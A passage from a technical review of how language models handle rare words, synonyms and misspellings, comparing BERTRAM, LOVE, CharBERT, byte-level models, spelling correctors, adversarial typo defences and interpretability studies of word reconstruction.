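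The explanation is plausible but untested. RoBERTa large is also about three times the size of BERT base, splits words differently and trained for longer, and any of these differences could have made it better at combining pieces. Liu and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on only BERT's 16 gigabytes of text, which would allow a direct test. If the amount of text is the cause, replacing the pieces should harm that version much less than the full one. Another test would keep RoBERTa as it is and give BERTRAM contexts from RoBERTa's own pretraining text.

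### Words seen up to 1,000 times

BERTRAM's advantage over plain BERT was about the same at all word frequencies up to 100 occurrences, the cut-off for the rarified datasets. This suggested that more frequent words might benefit too, so Schick and Schütze built MNLI-1000, a version of MNLI with a cut-off of 1,000 occurrences. Because the higher cut-off made many more synonyms available, they left out misspellings. Leaving them out also separates the effect of frequency from that of misspelling, which the original datasets mix.

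For words with fewer than 125 occurrences, the gains were similar to those on the original MNLI, so they don't depend on misspellings. With the slash variant, BERT improved considerably in every frequency range up to 1,000 occurrences, while RoBERTa improved only for words with fewer than 500. In-domain texts no longer helped once a word had at least 250 occurrences, as one would expect, since three more sentences add little to several hundred.

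These results fit the explanation based on pretraining text. By the same rough conversion, 500 occurrences in the reference corpora correspond to about 9,000 in RoBERTa's pretraining text, while even 1,000 correspond to about 1,800 in BERT's. If a learned vector stops helping once a word appears several thousand times in a model's pretraining text, RoBERTa would reach that point within the tested range and BERT would not. But the pattern would be similar if larger models needed fewer examples per word.

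Phelps (2022), in *drsphelps at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, used BERTRAM to make vectors for idioms such as "swan song", whose meaning doesn't follow from their words. The task was to rate how similar two sentences are. Performance was measured by the rank correlation with the correct ratings, which is 1 if both put the sentence pairs in the same order. The correlation rose quickly as the number of contexts per idiom increased from 1 to 15, then levelled off, with the best result at 150.

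The quality of the contexts also mattered. The sentences collected automatically for "fish story" included some about the film *A Fish Story* and others about actual fish. When Phelps removed sentences containing proper names or misuses by hand and drew ten of the remaining sentences for each idiom, the correlation on English idioms rose from 0.406 to 0.450. For "panda car", a British term for a police car, it rose from 0.399 to 0.851, though it fell for some idioms. A larger corpus may therefore help BERTRAM less than Schick and Schütze's explanation implies, unless it also supplies better sentences.

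### Ordinary text and later use

Schick and Schütze don't report how the vectors affect accuracy on the unaltered test sets. If only rare words receive a learned vector, the classifier's answers can't change for texts without rare words. But ordinary texts contain many rare words that have little to do with the label, such as surnames and product names, and a poor vector for one of them could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

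Even a small loss of this kind would matter. If one item in a hundred depends on a rare word, and the vectors raise accuracy on those items by 9.3 points, as on MNLI, overall accuracy rises by only 0.09 points. A loss of 0.1 points on the other items would cancel that gain. Doubling words during fine-tuning might also affect accuracy on clean text, but Schick and Schütze do not report checking this. They also do not report how much scores vary between fine-tuning runs, so small gains such as RoBERTa's 0.9 points on AG's News are hard to judge.

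Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on the rarified datasets or used those datasets since. BERTRAM has had some later use, mostly for idioms. Phelps's system came first of six in one part of a 2022 competition and second of five in another. In the first part, its correlation on English idioms was 0.442, compared with 0.249 for the organisers' baseline. But according to the organisers' report, *SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022), the baseline represented each idiom by a single random vector, so this comparison doesn't show that BERTRAM's vectors are better than BERT's own pieces. In the second part, where systems could train on labelled idioms, the scores were closer, at 0.486 for Phelps's system and 0.411 for the baseline.

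Phelps also reports a correlation of 0.871 for English in the first part on general sentence pairs, which don't necessarily contain idioms, compared with 0.830 for the baseline. This is weak evidence that the added vectors don't reduce accuracy on ordinary text, since the systems may have differed in other ways.

Another idiom study, *Sample Efficient Approaches for Idiomaticity Detection* (2022), points out that the method requires knowing in advance which phrases need a vector. For single words, a frequency count can identify which ones need a vector, but someone still has to collect contexts for every new rare word and run BERTRAM on them. Each BERTRAM model also works only with the pretrained model it was made for, so the idiom studies needed separate BERTRAM models for English, Portuguese and Galician.

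*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a more recent study of small generative models, uses its own test words. It pairs 429 rare words such as "gasconade" and "recondite" with common synonyms, and adds 100 common words as a control. A language model generated the list, so the researchers checked that every word exists and released the results with the list.

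## Character inputs, spelling correction and training on noisy text

BERTRAM computes a word's vector partly from other sentences that contain the word, but a misspelling may occur only in the text being classified. Other methods don't need such sentences. Some compute a vector from the spelling alone, or build a model that takes letters as input instead of word pieces. Others correct the text before the model processes it, or train the model on text with errors. Researchers have tested these methods on different texts with different errors, so comparing scores from separate papers doesn't show which method is best.

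### LOVE, an add-on that learns from spelling

LOVE (Learning Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings), which Chen and colleagues published in 2022, is a small network that produces a single vector for each word that BERT would split into pieces. It processes the word's letters and pieces together, and its vector replaces the pieces' input embeddings. BERT's own parameters stay the same. LOVE learns by mimicking the input embeddings of words that BERT keeps whole. The version for BERT has 16 million parameters, compared with 110 million in BERT base.

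MIMICK and BERTRAM minimise the squared distance to the right word's vector, which does nothing to keep the new vector away from wrong words. LOVE uses a contrastive loss, which does both:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the computed vector and its target, and each s⁻ is the similarity to another word in the same training batch. The constant τ is 0.07, and such a small value makes the closest wrong words count far more than the others. Suppose s⁺ is 0.8 and the batch contains only one other word. If s⁻ is 0.3, the loss is below 0.001 and training changes almost nothing. If s⁻ is 0.7, the loss is 0.21 and training pushes the vector away from the wrong word.

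Most words in a batch are easy to tell apart, so Chen and colleagues add three "hard negatives" for each training word. These are words spelled similarly but with different meanings, such as "dispelling" for "misspelling".

LOVE's training procedure also alters most of the training words before the model processes them. In 28% of cases it swaps, drops, adds or mistypes a letter, so LOVE has to produce the vector of "misspelling" from "mispelling", for example. In another 36% it replaces the word with a synonym, and LOVE has to produce the original word's vector from the substitute. The remaining 36% stay unchanged. The synonyms are words with similar vectors in FastText, an older table of word vectors, so many are probably related words rather than true synonyms.

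Chen and colleagues tested which of these choices mattered by using LOVE to produce all the word vectors for a small classifier on clean SST-2 sentences. The classifier's accuracy was 81.4%. It fell to 76.0% when squared distance replaced the contrastive loss, and to 78.6% without hard negatives. Removing both the hard negatives and the altered words lowered it only slightly further, to 78.2%, though alterations might matter more on misspelled text.

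LOVE was tested with BERT on SST-2 sentences damaged in two ways. One version had a fixed number of typos in each sentence, and in the other, a program gave a share of the words errors like those a text scanner makes.

| Damage | BERT | BERT with LOVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 1 typo per sentence | 77.2% | 81.4% |
| 2 typos per sentence | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| 3 typos per sentence | 69.4% | 73.6% |
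| 10% of words | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| 30% of words | 78.9% | 83.7% |
| 50% of words | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| 70% of words | 69.0% | 72.7% |
| 90% of words | 60.1% | 63.3% |

With one typo per sentence, LOVE restores 4.2 of the 14.3 points (29%) that BERT lost. When 90% of the words contain scanning errors, it restores only 10% of the loss.

The two halves of the table are hard to reconcile. When 10% of the words have scanning errors, a 20-word sentence has two damaged words on average, yet BERT loses only 3.3 points, compared with 14.3 for a single typo. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they placed the typos. The 14.3-point loss is more than twice what Sun and colleagues measured for a typo in a random word, so it seems high for an ordinary typo. LOVE's gain of 4.2 points may therefore also be higher than a user would see.

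Replacing the vectors of the pieces with LOVE's vector worked better than combining them. With one typo per sentence, adding LOVE's vector to the vector of each piece left accuracy at 77.2%, and a learned weighted mix raised it to 79.6%. BERTRAM did better when BERT kept the pieces, but in that setup the pieces and the new vector were in separate positions, divided by a slash. Chen and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

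LOVE left accuracy on clean SST-2 unchanged, but it lowered BERT's F1 score for finding names in clean news articles from 91.2 to 89.9. On this task, it helped only once half the words had errors. BERT splits many names into pieces. The words it splits make up 18% of all words in this dataset but contain 45% of the names, according to *CharBERT* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2020). LOVE discards these pieces, even though BERT had learned to use them.

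LOVE also can't repair a typo that produces another common word. If someone types "now" for "not", LOVE never processes it because "now" is already in BERT's vocabulary. And because LOVE doesn't use the surrounding sentence, it gives an ambiguous misspelling the same vector in every context.

### CharacterBERT and CharBERT

Two models from 2020 gave BERT access to letters throughout its training. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) removed word pieces altogether. A small convolutional network, which detects patterns in short strings of letters, turns each whole word into one vector, and BERT's usual layers process the result. A typo changes only some of the word's letter patterns, and the word still takes up one position.

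Medical versions of BERT and CharacterBERT were tested on pairs of sentences from clinical notes, with the same three labels as MNLI. On clean text, CharacterBERT was less than a point ahead of BERT. When 40% of the words in the test set were misspelled, it was about 5 points ahead. Adding misspellings to the training data as well made both models more robust, and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

CharacterBERT's new input layer made it slightly smaller than BERT, but pretraining took 55 hours instead of 26.5 on the same hardware. Pretraining was slower mainly because BERT also uses its table of word pieces to predict masked words, and CharacterBERT has no such table. Fine-tuning took 19% longer on average. Running the finished model was slightly faster, since words that BERT would split take only one position.

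CharBERT keeps BERT's word pieces and adds a second channel for letters. Ma and colleagues combine the two channels after every layer and then separate them again, so that each can use information from the other. The letter channel adds only 5 million parameters. They started from the pretrained BERT and trained it further on Wikipedia, which took about five days on two graphics processors. During this training, they misspelled 15% of the words and trained the letter channel to predict the correct word from a list of 30,000.

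One experiment with CharBERT is among the more useful because it compares the model with other repairs on the same test items. The task, QNLI, is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In the misspelled version, every word of at least four letters, about 52% of all words, has a random typo. The models compared below include one with a word recogniser, a program that corrects the text first.

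| Model | Clean | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT with a word recogniser | 84.0% | 76.1% |
| BERT with further training on misspelled text | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| CharBERT without training on misspelled words | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| CharBERT | 91.7% | 80.1% |

CharBERT's improvement comes less from access to letters than from training on misspelled words. Without those words in its training, CharBERT gained 4.9 points over BERT on misspelled text. BERT, which has no letter channel, gained 12.4 points from the same amount of further training on misspelled text. Combining the letter channel with this training gained 16.7 points. A model that reads every letter of "ansers" may still not connect it with "answers" unless its training makes that connection useful.

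Ma and colleagues also measured how much misspellings changed words' contextual vectors in another dataset. Contrary to their expectation, the most robust model had the least stable vectors. The average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in the clean and misspelled texts was 0.88 for BERT, 0.92 for BERT with further training on misspelled text, and 0.80 for CharBERT. So a misspelled word's vector doesn't have to match the correct word's vector, as long as the layers and the classifier can use it. This weakens the case for judging a repair by cosine similarity alone.

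### Byte-level models since 2024

Generative models that read text byte by byte used to need too much computation to train at scale, because a text has several times as many bytes as tokens. (In English, a byte is normally one character.) *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation by grouping the bytes. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new group starts wherever the prediction is highly uncertain. A light encoder turns each group into a vector, a large model processes these vectors, and a light decoder converts the output back into bytes. The encoder also looks up vectors for overlapping strings of three to eight bytes, much as BERTRAM does with letters.

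They compared an 8-billion-parameter version with a model of the same size that was trained on the same data but used the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3. They tested the models on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Llama 3.1, which is also the same size, was trained on 16 times as much data.

| Text | Llama 3 tokenizer | Llama 3.1 | Byte Latent Transformer |
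|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| Average of five alterations | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

Reading bytes raised the average score on altered text by 7.4 points over the model with the same training data, but Llama 3.1, which uses a tokenizer, reached the same average. The improvement also varied with the type of alteration. When 10% of the characters were missing, the byte-level model lost 22.4 points and the model with the same training data lost 25.3, so reading bytes prevented only about a ninth of the loss. Much of the average comes from alterations that are rare in ordinary typing, such as random capitals and capital letters separated by spaces.

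Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, group the bytes more simply, by splitting the text at spaces. A small encoder turns each word's bytes into one vector, as in CharacterBERT, and a large model processes these vectors. The researchers trained versions on the same data and with the same computation as ordinary models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The two designs did about equally well on clean text.

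They then scrambled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word of the prompts. The hierarchical models lost less accuracy than the ordinary ones for every kind of alteration and at every size. With prompts in capitals, the ordinary model lost three times as much accuracy as the hierarchical one. In one example, the hierarchical model continued "The quick brwon" with "fox jumps over the lazy dog", while the ordinary model continued with "-out of the 1980s".

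The hierarchical design needs more memory for its parameters. The largest hierarchical model has 9.2 billion parameters in its main part, compared with 7 billion in the whole ordinary model. The design also depends on correct spacing, since a missing space merges two words into one vector. Neither study tested topic or sentiment classification, so the size of the benefit for a spam filter, for example, is unknown.

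Grouping the bytes may also make the letters harder to use. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained small models of several designs to carry out instructions such as inserting a letter into a word. When these exercises made up 1% of the further training data, a model that processed single bytes in all 24 layers scored 55.8%, a model with ordinary tokens scored 33.1%, and a hierarchical model resembling the Byte Latent Transformer scored 17.8%. The single-byte model took about twice as long to train as the hierarchical one and more than three times as long as the model with tokens.

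Edman and Fraser didn't test whether models understand misspelled words, which is a different skill from manipulating letters. A person who reads "ansers" as "answers" may not notice which letter is missing. The results do suggest that a model with bytes as its input won't necessarily retain information about them in its later layers.

Another method needs less computation because it keeps the tokenizer and adds spelling information to the input embeddings. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) give each of the 256 possible bytes its own vector. For each token, they add up the vectors of its first 16 bytes, adjusted for position, and average the result with the token's usual embedding. This requires almost no extra computation. In a model with about 900 million parameters, accuracy at counting how often a letter occurs in a word rose from 12.6% to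 27.4%. Models with these embeddings also predicted ordinary text as well as standard models trained with about 8% more computation.

Knowledge of spelling can't explain most of that second gain, though. When Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random, nearly three quarters of the improvement in prediction remained. They didn't test misspelled text. A typo would still change how the tokenizer splits the word, and the model would have to combine the letters of the new pieces itself. For now, the method also requires pretraining a new model, so it can't repair an existing classifier.

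### Correcting the text first

A spelling corrector can be placed in front of any classifier without changing it. In principle, a corrector that sees the string s should choose the word w for which

P(w) × P(s | w)

is highest. P(w) is how common the word is, or how well it fits the sentence, and P(s | w) is the probability that someone who meant w would type s. For "ansers", "answers" is common and one missing letter is a likely error, so the choice is easy.

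"Meliorate" is harder because it is already spelled correctly. If the corrector's dictionary doesn't contain it, P(w) is zero for the right choice, and the corrector must choose another word, such as "celebrate", which differs by only three letters. A corrector could leave unknown words unchanged unless a close match exists, but it would then miss the worst misspellings.

Chen and colleagues tested a simple corrector that picks the dictionary word with the smallest edit distance, the number of letters one must add, delete or change to turn one word into another. They used it with FastText vectors and a small classifier, not with BERT, and damaged 70% of the words with scanning errors. On SST-2, correction raised accuracy from 60.5% to 67.4%, and LOVE's vectors raised it to 73.2%. Correction did better than LOVE on another set of film reviews (68.3% against 66.7%) and on both name-finding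 tests.

The corrector took 380 seconds for 10,000 words, while LOVE took 0.9. Its dictionary contained only the first 20,000 of FastText's two million words, to save time. With a larger dictionary, the corrector would leave more rare words unchanged but would also have more wrong matches to choose from for a misspelling.

In 2019, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed a better-known corrector, a neural word recogniser designed to recover the original words of a misspelled sentence. In Ma and colleagues' comparison above, it raised BERT's accuracy on misspelled text by 12.7 points but lowered it by 6.7 on clean text, because it replaced words that were already correct. If all misspelled texts were as badly damaged as in that test, the recogniser would raise overall accuracy only when they made up more than about 35% of the input. With milder damage, the share would probably have to be higher.

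These figures may be worse than necessary, since Ma and colleagues used the pretrained recogniser without adapting it to their texts. Chen and colleagues report that the recogniser lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by only 0.5 to 2 points. They note that a corrector might, for example, change "aleph" to "alpha", which could ruin a mathematical statement. The classifier can't undo such a change because it never receives the original word.

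Robust encodings, which Jones, Jia and colleagues introduced in 2020, group words and their possible misspellings into clusters in advance, using edit distance. They then replace every word in a cluster with its most frequent member, without trying to find the intended word. A typo has no effect if the misspelling is in the same cluster as the intended word. But a cluster can also contain different words. If "dull" and "full" share a cluster, the classifier can't tell them apart even when they are spelled correctly.

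Jezabek and Singh (2022) measured both effects in *MockingBERT*. Their search for harmful typos starts with the words most typical of the label the classifier has chosen. It changes up to ten words by one edit each, trying up to four edits per word and keeping the most harmful. A second version can also split or join words by adding or deleting spaces. The table shows BERT's accuracy with no repair, with the better of the two kinds of robust encodings, and with their own method, MockingBERT.

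| Test items | BERT | Robust encodings | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, clean | 91.4% | 75.8% | 86.2% |
| SST-2, letters changed | 42.2% | 72.6% | 57.0% |
| SST-2, letters and spaces changed | 38.8% | 33.8% | 56.8% |
| IMDb, clean | 88.0% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| IMDb, letters changed | 60.6% | 72.0% | 70.6% |
| IMDb, letters and spaces changed | 58.6% | 53.8% | 69.0% |

On SST-2, the search for harmful letter changes lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points with the robust encodings, but using them had already lowered accuracy on clean text by 15.6 points. That loss may be acceptable for a filter that people constantly try to evade, but hardly for one that mostly processes ordinary messages. The encodings did worse than plain BERT when the search could also change spaces, because Jones and colleagues hadn't designed them for such errors.

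### Training on misspelled text

MockingBERT replaces BERT's tokenizer and its table of input embeddings with a network that reads a sentence letter by letter, including the spaces. At each letter, it predicts whether a token ends there and, if so, produces a vector for that token. Jezabek and Singh trained it on 64,000 sentences from books. They inserted typos into the sentences and trained the network to reproduce the input embeddings BERT would have used for the original text. The method is a form of mimicking that includes misspellings in its training, and the fine-tuned classifier that receives its vectors needs no retraining.

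A corrector must choose one word, but MockingBERT can represent more than one possibility. If the letters could mean either "then" or "than", its vector can lie between the two, and BERT's layers can use the rest of the sentence to distinguish them. With MockingBERT, accuracy on clean text fell by 5.2 points on SST-2 and 1.2 on IMDb. It did not fall on Yelp reviews with two labels, where accuracy under the search for letter changes rose from 71.2% to 88.6%. Each test set had only 500 items, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

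As with CharBERT, access to letters wasn't enough. When Jezabek and Singh trained MockingBERT only on clean sentences, its accuracy on IMDb under the search was 56.4%, below plain BERT's 60.6%. Adding typos to the training text raised it to 70.6%. Training also worked best against the kinds of typos it included. A version trained only on letter changes reached 74.4% against such changes but fell to 60.2% when the search could also change spaces.

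The simplest approach is to leave BERT as it is and add typos to its training texts, but the evidence is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' test, further pretraining on misspelled text raised BERT's accuracy by 12.4 points without lowering its accuracy on clean text. Fine-tuning on misspelled text also made BERT more robust in El Boukkouri and colleagues' experiment. But when Jezabek and Singh fine-tuned BERT on IMDb reviews with typos, its accuracy under their search fell from 60.6% to 53.6%, although its accuracy on clean text rose slightly.

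The search is a likely reason for this difference, since the other two studies used random typos. A seven-letter word such as "answers" has nearly 400 misspellings that differ from it by one added, dropped or changed letter or by one swap. BERT may split many of them into different pieces, and fine-tuning covers only a few. A search can find misspellings that fine-tuning did not cover. A network that reads letters has an advantage because most of these misspellings share most of their letters, so what it learns from one can carry over to the others.

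Training on altered text can also include synonyms, as when Hauser and colleagues replaced words with similar ones in BERT's training texts. This makes a classifier less dependent on any single word, but it teaches the meaning of a rare word only if that word is among the substitutes.

### Correcting the hidden vector

Another approach corrects the vector that represents the whole text, just before the classifier chooses a label, and leaves the text and input embeddings unchanged. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen Minh and Luu (2022) started from the idea that the vectors of normal texts fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors. They trained a generative model to describe that part, called a manifold, and replaced each new text's vector with a nearby point on it. They report better results against attacks than earlier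 defences, with no effect on accuracy on unaltered text.

Dang and Ma (2026), in *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, refined this idea. Their system has two parts:

- The first learns how densely the vectors of clean texts fill each region, and uses this to flag vectors that lie outside the usual regions.
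- The second moves a flagged vector back to the manifold along the shortest path.

The system was more robust than earlier methods on three datasets and against several kinds of attack. Its accuracy on clean text rose slightly, whereas word recognition and robust encodings lost accuracy. A method that leaves normal vectors unchanged should not hurt accuracy on clean text. The system's two parts still have to be trained on vectors from the classifier's own encoder.

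A defence that works against attacks may not work on ordinary rare words. Tuck and Verma found that texts altered by a search are unusually unstable, so a small shift may be enough to restore the right label. An accidental misspelling causes a different problem if BERT extracts nothing from the word. Suppose "tedious" is the only word of judgement in a review, and a typo makes it unreadable to BERT. The review's vector may then look like that of a normal review without an opinion, so the system would not flag it. Even if it did, the nearest normal vector could be that of a positive review, because the information that distinguishes positive from negative is missing.

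### What letters reveal about a synonym

All the methods that use letters depend on connecting a misspelling such as "ansers" to a word that BERT already knows. Each makes the connection with a dictionary, a computed vector or the layers of the model itself.

The spelling of "meliorate" doesn't show that it means "improve", because the link between spelling and meaning is mostly conventional. Spelling helps when a rare word has familiar parts, as "washables" does, but words with similar spellings can have different meanings, which is why LOVE needs hard negatives.

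LOVE's synonym training may help with this, but only for words that already have a vector. LOVE can learn to give a known word a vector close to its neighbour's, as it might with "enhance" and "improve". If "meliorate" isn't in the table that supplies the neighbours, it never appears in training, and LOVE has to derive its vector from its letters alone. Byte-level models have the same limitation. They can represent every letter of "meliorate", but like any other model, they have to learn its meaning from texts that contain it.

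The experiments can't show how large this limitation is, because they tested changes to letters, capitals and spaces but not rare synonyms. MIMICK's poor results on the rarified datasets can't show this either, because MIMICK did badly on misspellings as well as synonyms.

A corrector could handle both misspellings and rare synonyms if it knew enough words to replace a rare synonym with a common one. Mozes and colleagues make such replacements using a thesaurus and word counts. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) instead uses a large language model to rewrite the whole text before the classifier labels it, and reports that this improved a classifier's performance under attack by more than 65%. A rewrite can correct a misspelled word and explain a rare one in the same step, if the language model knows the rare word and doesn't change the meaning of the rest.

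## What larger models recover, and what they still miss

A large language model can rewrite a misspelled or unusual word for a classifier only if it can handle the word itself. Its tokenizer gives it no advantage, because most generative models still process subword tokens, and Tao and colleagues found that one wrong letter changes about three of them. But RoBERTa's smaller gain from BERTRAM suggested that models trained on more text need less help with rare words. There is also direct evidence that larger models combine the pieces of a split word into a single vector in their early layers. BERTRAM supplies such a vector from outside, so a model that always combined the pieces successfully would not need BERTRAM.

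### Words rebuilt inside the model

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied mainly Llama 2 7B, a generative model from Meta with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They took words with their own vocabulary entry, such as "cats", and split them into random pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", for the model to process. After each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every input embedding in the vocabulary. They counted the word as recovered if the closest embedding was the one for the whole word. More than 80% of the words were recovered by layer 15, and 93.2% were recovered in at least one layer.

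They then swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in each word. The closest embedding was now the correct word's for only about 40% of the words at the best layer, and for 66% in at least one layer. A wrong letter is therefore a much larger problem for this model than a bad split alone, which is fairly minor. The figures for "at least one layer" are generous, since each word has 32 chances to match. But the 40% may be too pessimistic, because a model can use a vector that doesn't match the correct word's, as CharBERT did.

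Words without their own vocabulary entry have to be tested differently because they have no single embedding for comparison. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last piece and inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. The model reproduced the word in 64% of cases when the vectors came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", the set of words it can recognise from their pieces.

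The 22.6% may include words that Llama 2 can use correctly in a sentence but can't spell out from one vector. Spelling out a word also doesn't prove that the model has learned its meaning, just as a person can repeat "salsify" without knowing that it is a vegetable.

The recovered vectors can also serve as input embeddings. When Kaplan and colleagues added them to the vocabulary without changing the model's parameters, the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before or slightly better. So for many of the words it learned in training, Llama 2 already produces the kind of vector that BERTRAM has to learn separately.

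### How the pieces come together

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process to particular parts of Llama 2 7B. They also used words that have their own entry in the model's vocabulary, and compared the model's vectors for the whole word and the split word after all but the last layer or so. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

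Both words end in the piece "or", so the difference must come from information that reaches "or" from the piece before it. To find where this happens, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the vector for "poor". Copying the self-attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap, more than copying any other single component. In ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same copying closed only about 6%, so this layer treats split words differently.

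The result reversed for pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo". Copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention thus brings a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece's own vector.

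Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. The number of layers needed depended on how a model represents word order. Models with rotary encoding, a newer method, needed 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position, as BERT does, needed 5 to 10. If BERT base behaves like the second group, it may have few of its 12 layers left to work with the completed word.

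The two studies disagree about what the feed-forward network does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter gradually varied the strength of its output and found that the final vector changed smoothly, which they take as evidence against a simple look-up. On their account, an unfamiliar combination of pieces could produce a partly correct vector instead of none. But their method works only on words that have their own vocabulary entry, which excludes most rare words.

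When the model fails to recover a whole word's vector from its pieces, its predictions change. Busigin and Pinter ranked split words by how closely their vectors matched those of the whole words. The model's most likely next token was the same for the split and whole word 78% of the time in the top fifth, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. Even a sensible-looking split can fail. The model recovered "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced", but not from "advance" and "d". After the second split, it predicted continuations such as "raft", as if "d" were the start of a new word.

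### Neurons that respond to typos

A model can also use the rest of the sentence to work out a misspelled word. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model responsible for this. They gave models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families dictionary definitions and asked for the word, so that "a young swan" should produce "cygnet". They kept only the definitions for which the model gave the right word, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition.

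A typo also changes the number of tokens, so Tsuji and colleagues made a control version in which the spelling was correct but the word had as many pieces as the misspelled one. They then gave each neuron, a single number inside a feed-forward network, the score

Δ_n = s_n(typo) − max(s_n(clean), s_n(split))

where s_n is the neuron's average activity on each version of the text. A high score means that the neuron responds to the wrong letter and not just to the extra pieces.

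Tsuji and colleagues switched off the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on definitions with one typo fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean definitions fell even more, from 100% to 84%. As they acknowledge, the neurons evidently do general processing that misspelled text also requires. The attention heads that responded to typos drew on the context broadly rather than focusing on particular tokens.

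Larger models did better in this test. With one typo, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters got 86%, 93% and 95% right.

### Typing errors in small and medium-sized models

Most tests of how larger models handle misspellings use questions rather than classification. For TokSuite, a set of models and tests, Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same tokenizer and tested them on simple questions. When the English questions contained typos, scanning errors or similar noise, the model with 300 million parameters lost 20% of its accuracy, the 1-billion model 15%, and the 7-billion model 9%.

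Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size, because the average loss over all their alterations fell only from 26% in the two smaller models to 22% in the largest. That average includes mathematical notation, missing accents and decorative characters, but size made a considerable difference for ordinary misspellings in English. Twenty models from other developers, most trained on far more text, lost only 6% on average on the same kind of noise.

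These outside models still lost an average of 46% when letters were circled, raised or otherwise styled, which is a problem for moderation. A simple repair is to convert styled letters to plain ones. In the controlled comparison, one tokenizer that does this for most styled letters limited the loss to 11%, compared with an average loss of 53%.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduces the typo program MulTypo and tests 18 open models from three families. The table shows how much of their score the instruction-tuned versions lost with 10 typos per 100 words, averaged over five tasks and up to 12 languages.

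| Family and sizes | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models did better in two of the three model families. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but didn't make the models more robust. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't make them more robust either.

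Typos affected the classification task least. It used the same three labels as MNLI, and Qwen3's accuracy hardly changed at 10 typos per 100 words. Tang and colleagues used the same program to add typos at the same rate to English MNLI, where BERT base lost 7.2 points and RoBERTa lost 5.8.

A model that loses little accuracy to typos can still be the less accurate classifier. With 10 typos per 100 words, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B averaged about 56% accuracy across English, German, French and Hindi, while RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the task, still reached 77.4% in English. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but for a developer who has labelled examples, a larger model with a prompt won't necessarily do better on misspelled text than a small fine-tuned one.

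### GPT-5.4 and the problem of numbers

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They put one typo in each of 10% of the words, either replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. The scores are averages over four tests: yes-or-no questions about a passage, questions about everyday physical tasks, choosing how a text continues, and arithmetic word problems.

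| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost less than the small open models when letters were swapped, but it still lost 9.3 points to wrong-key typos, slightly more than the older GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the damage worse, because GPT-5.4's loss rose to 14.7 points with reasoning on. The evidence for this is weaker because they gave the GPT models only 100 questions per test. Each average therefore has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the extra loss of 5.4 points could be partly chance.

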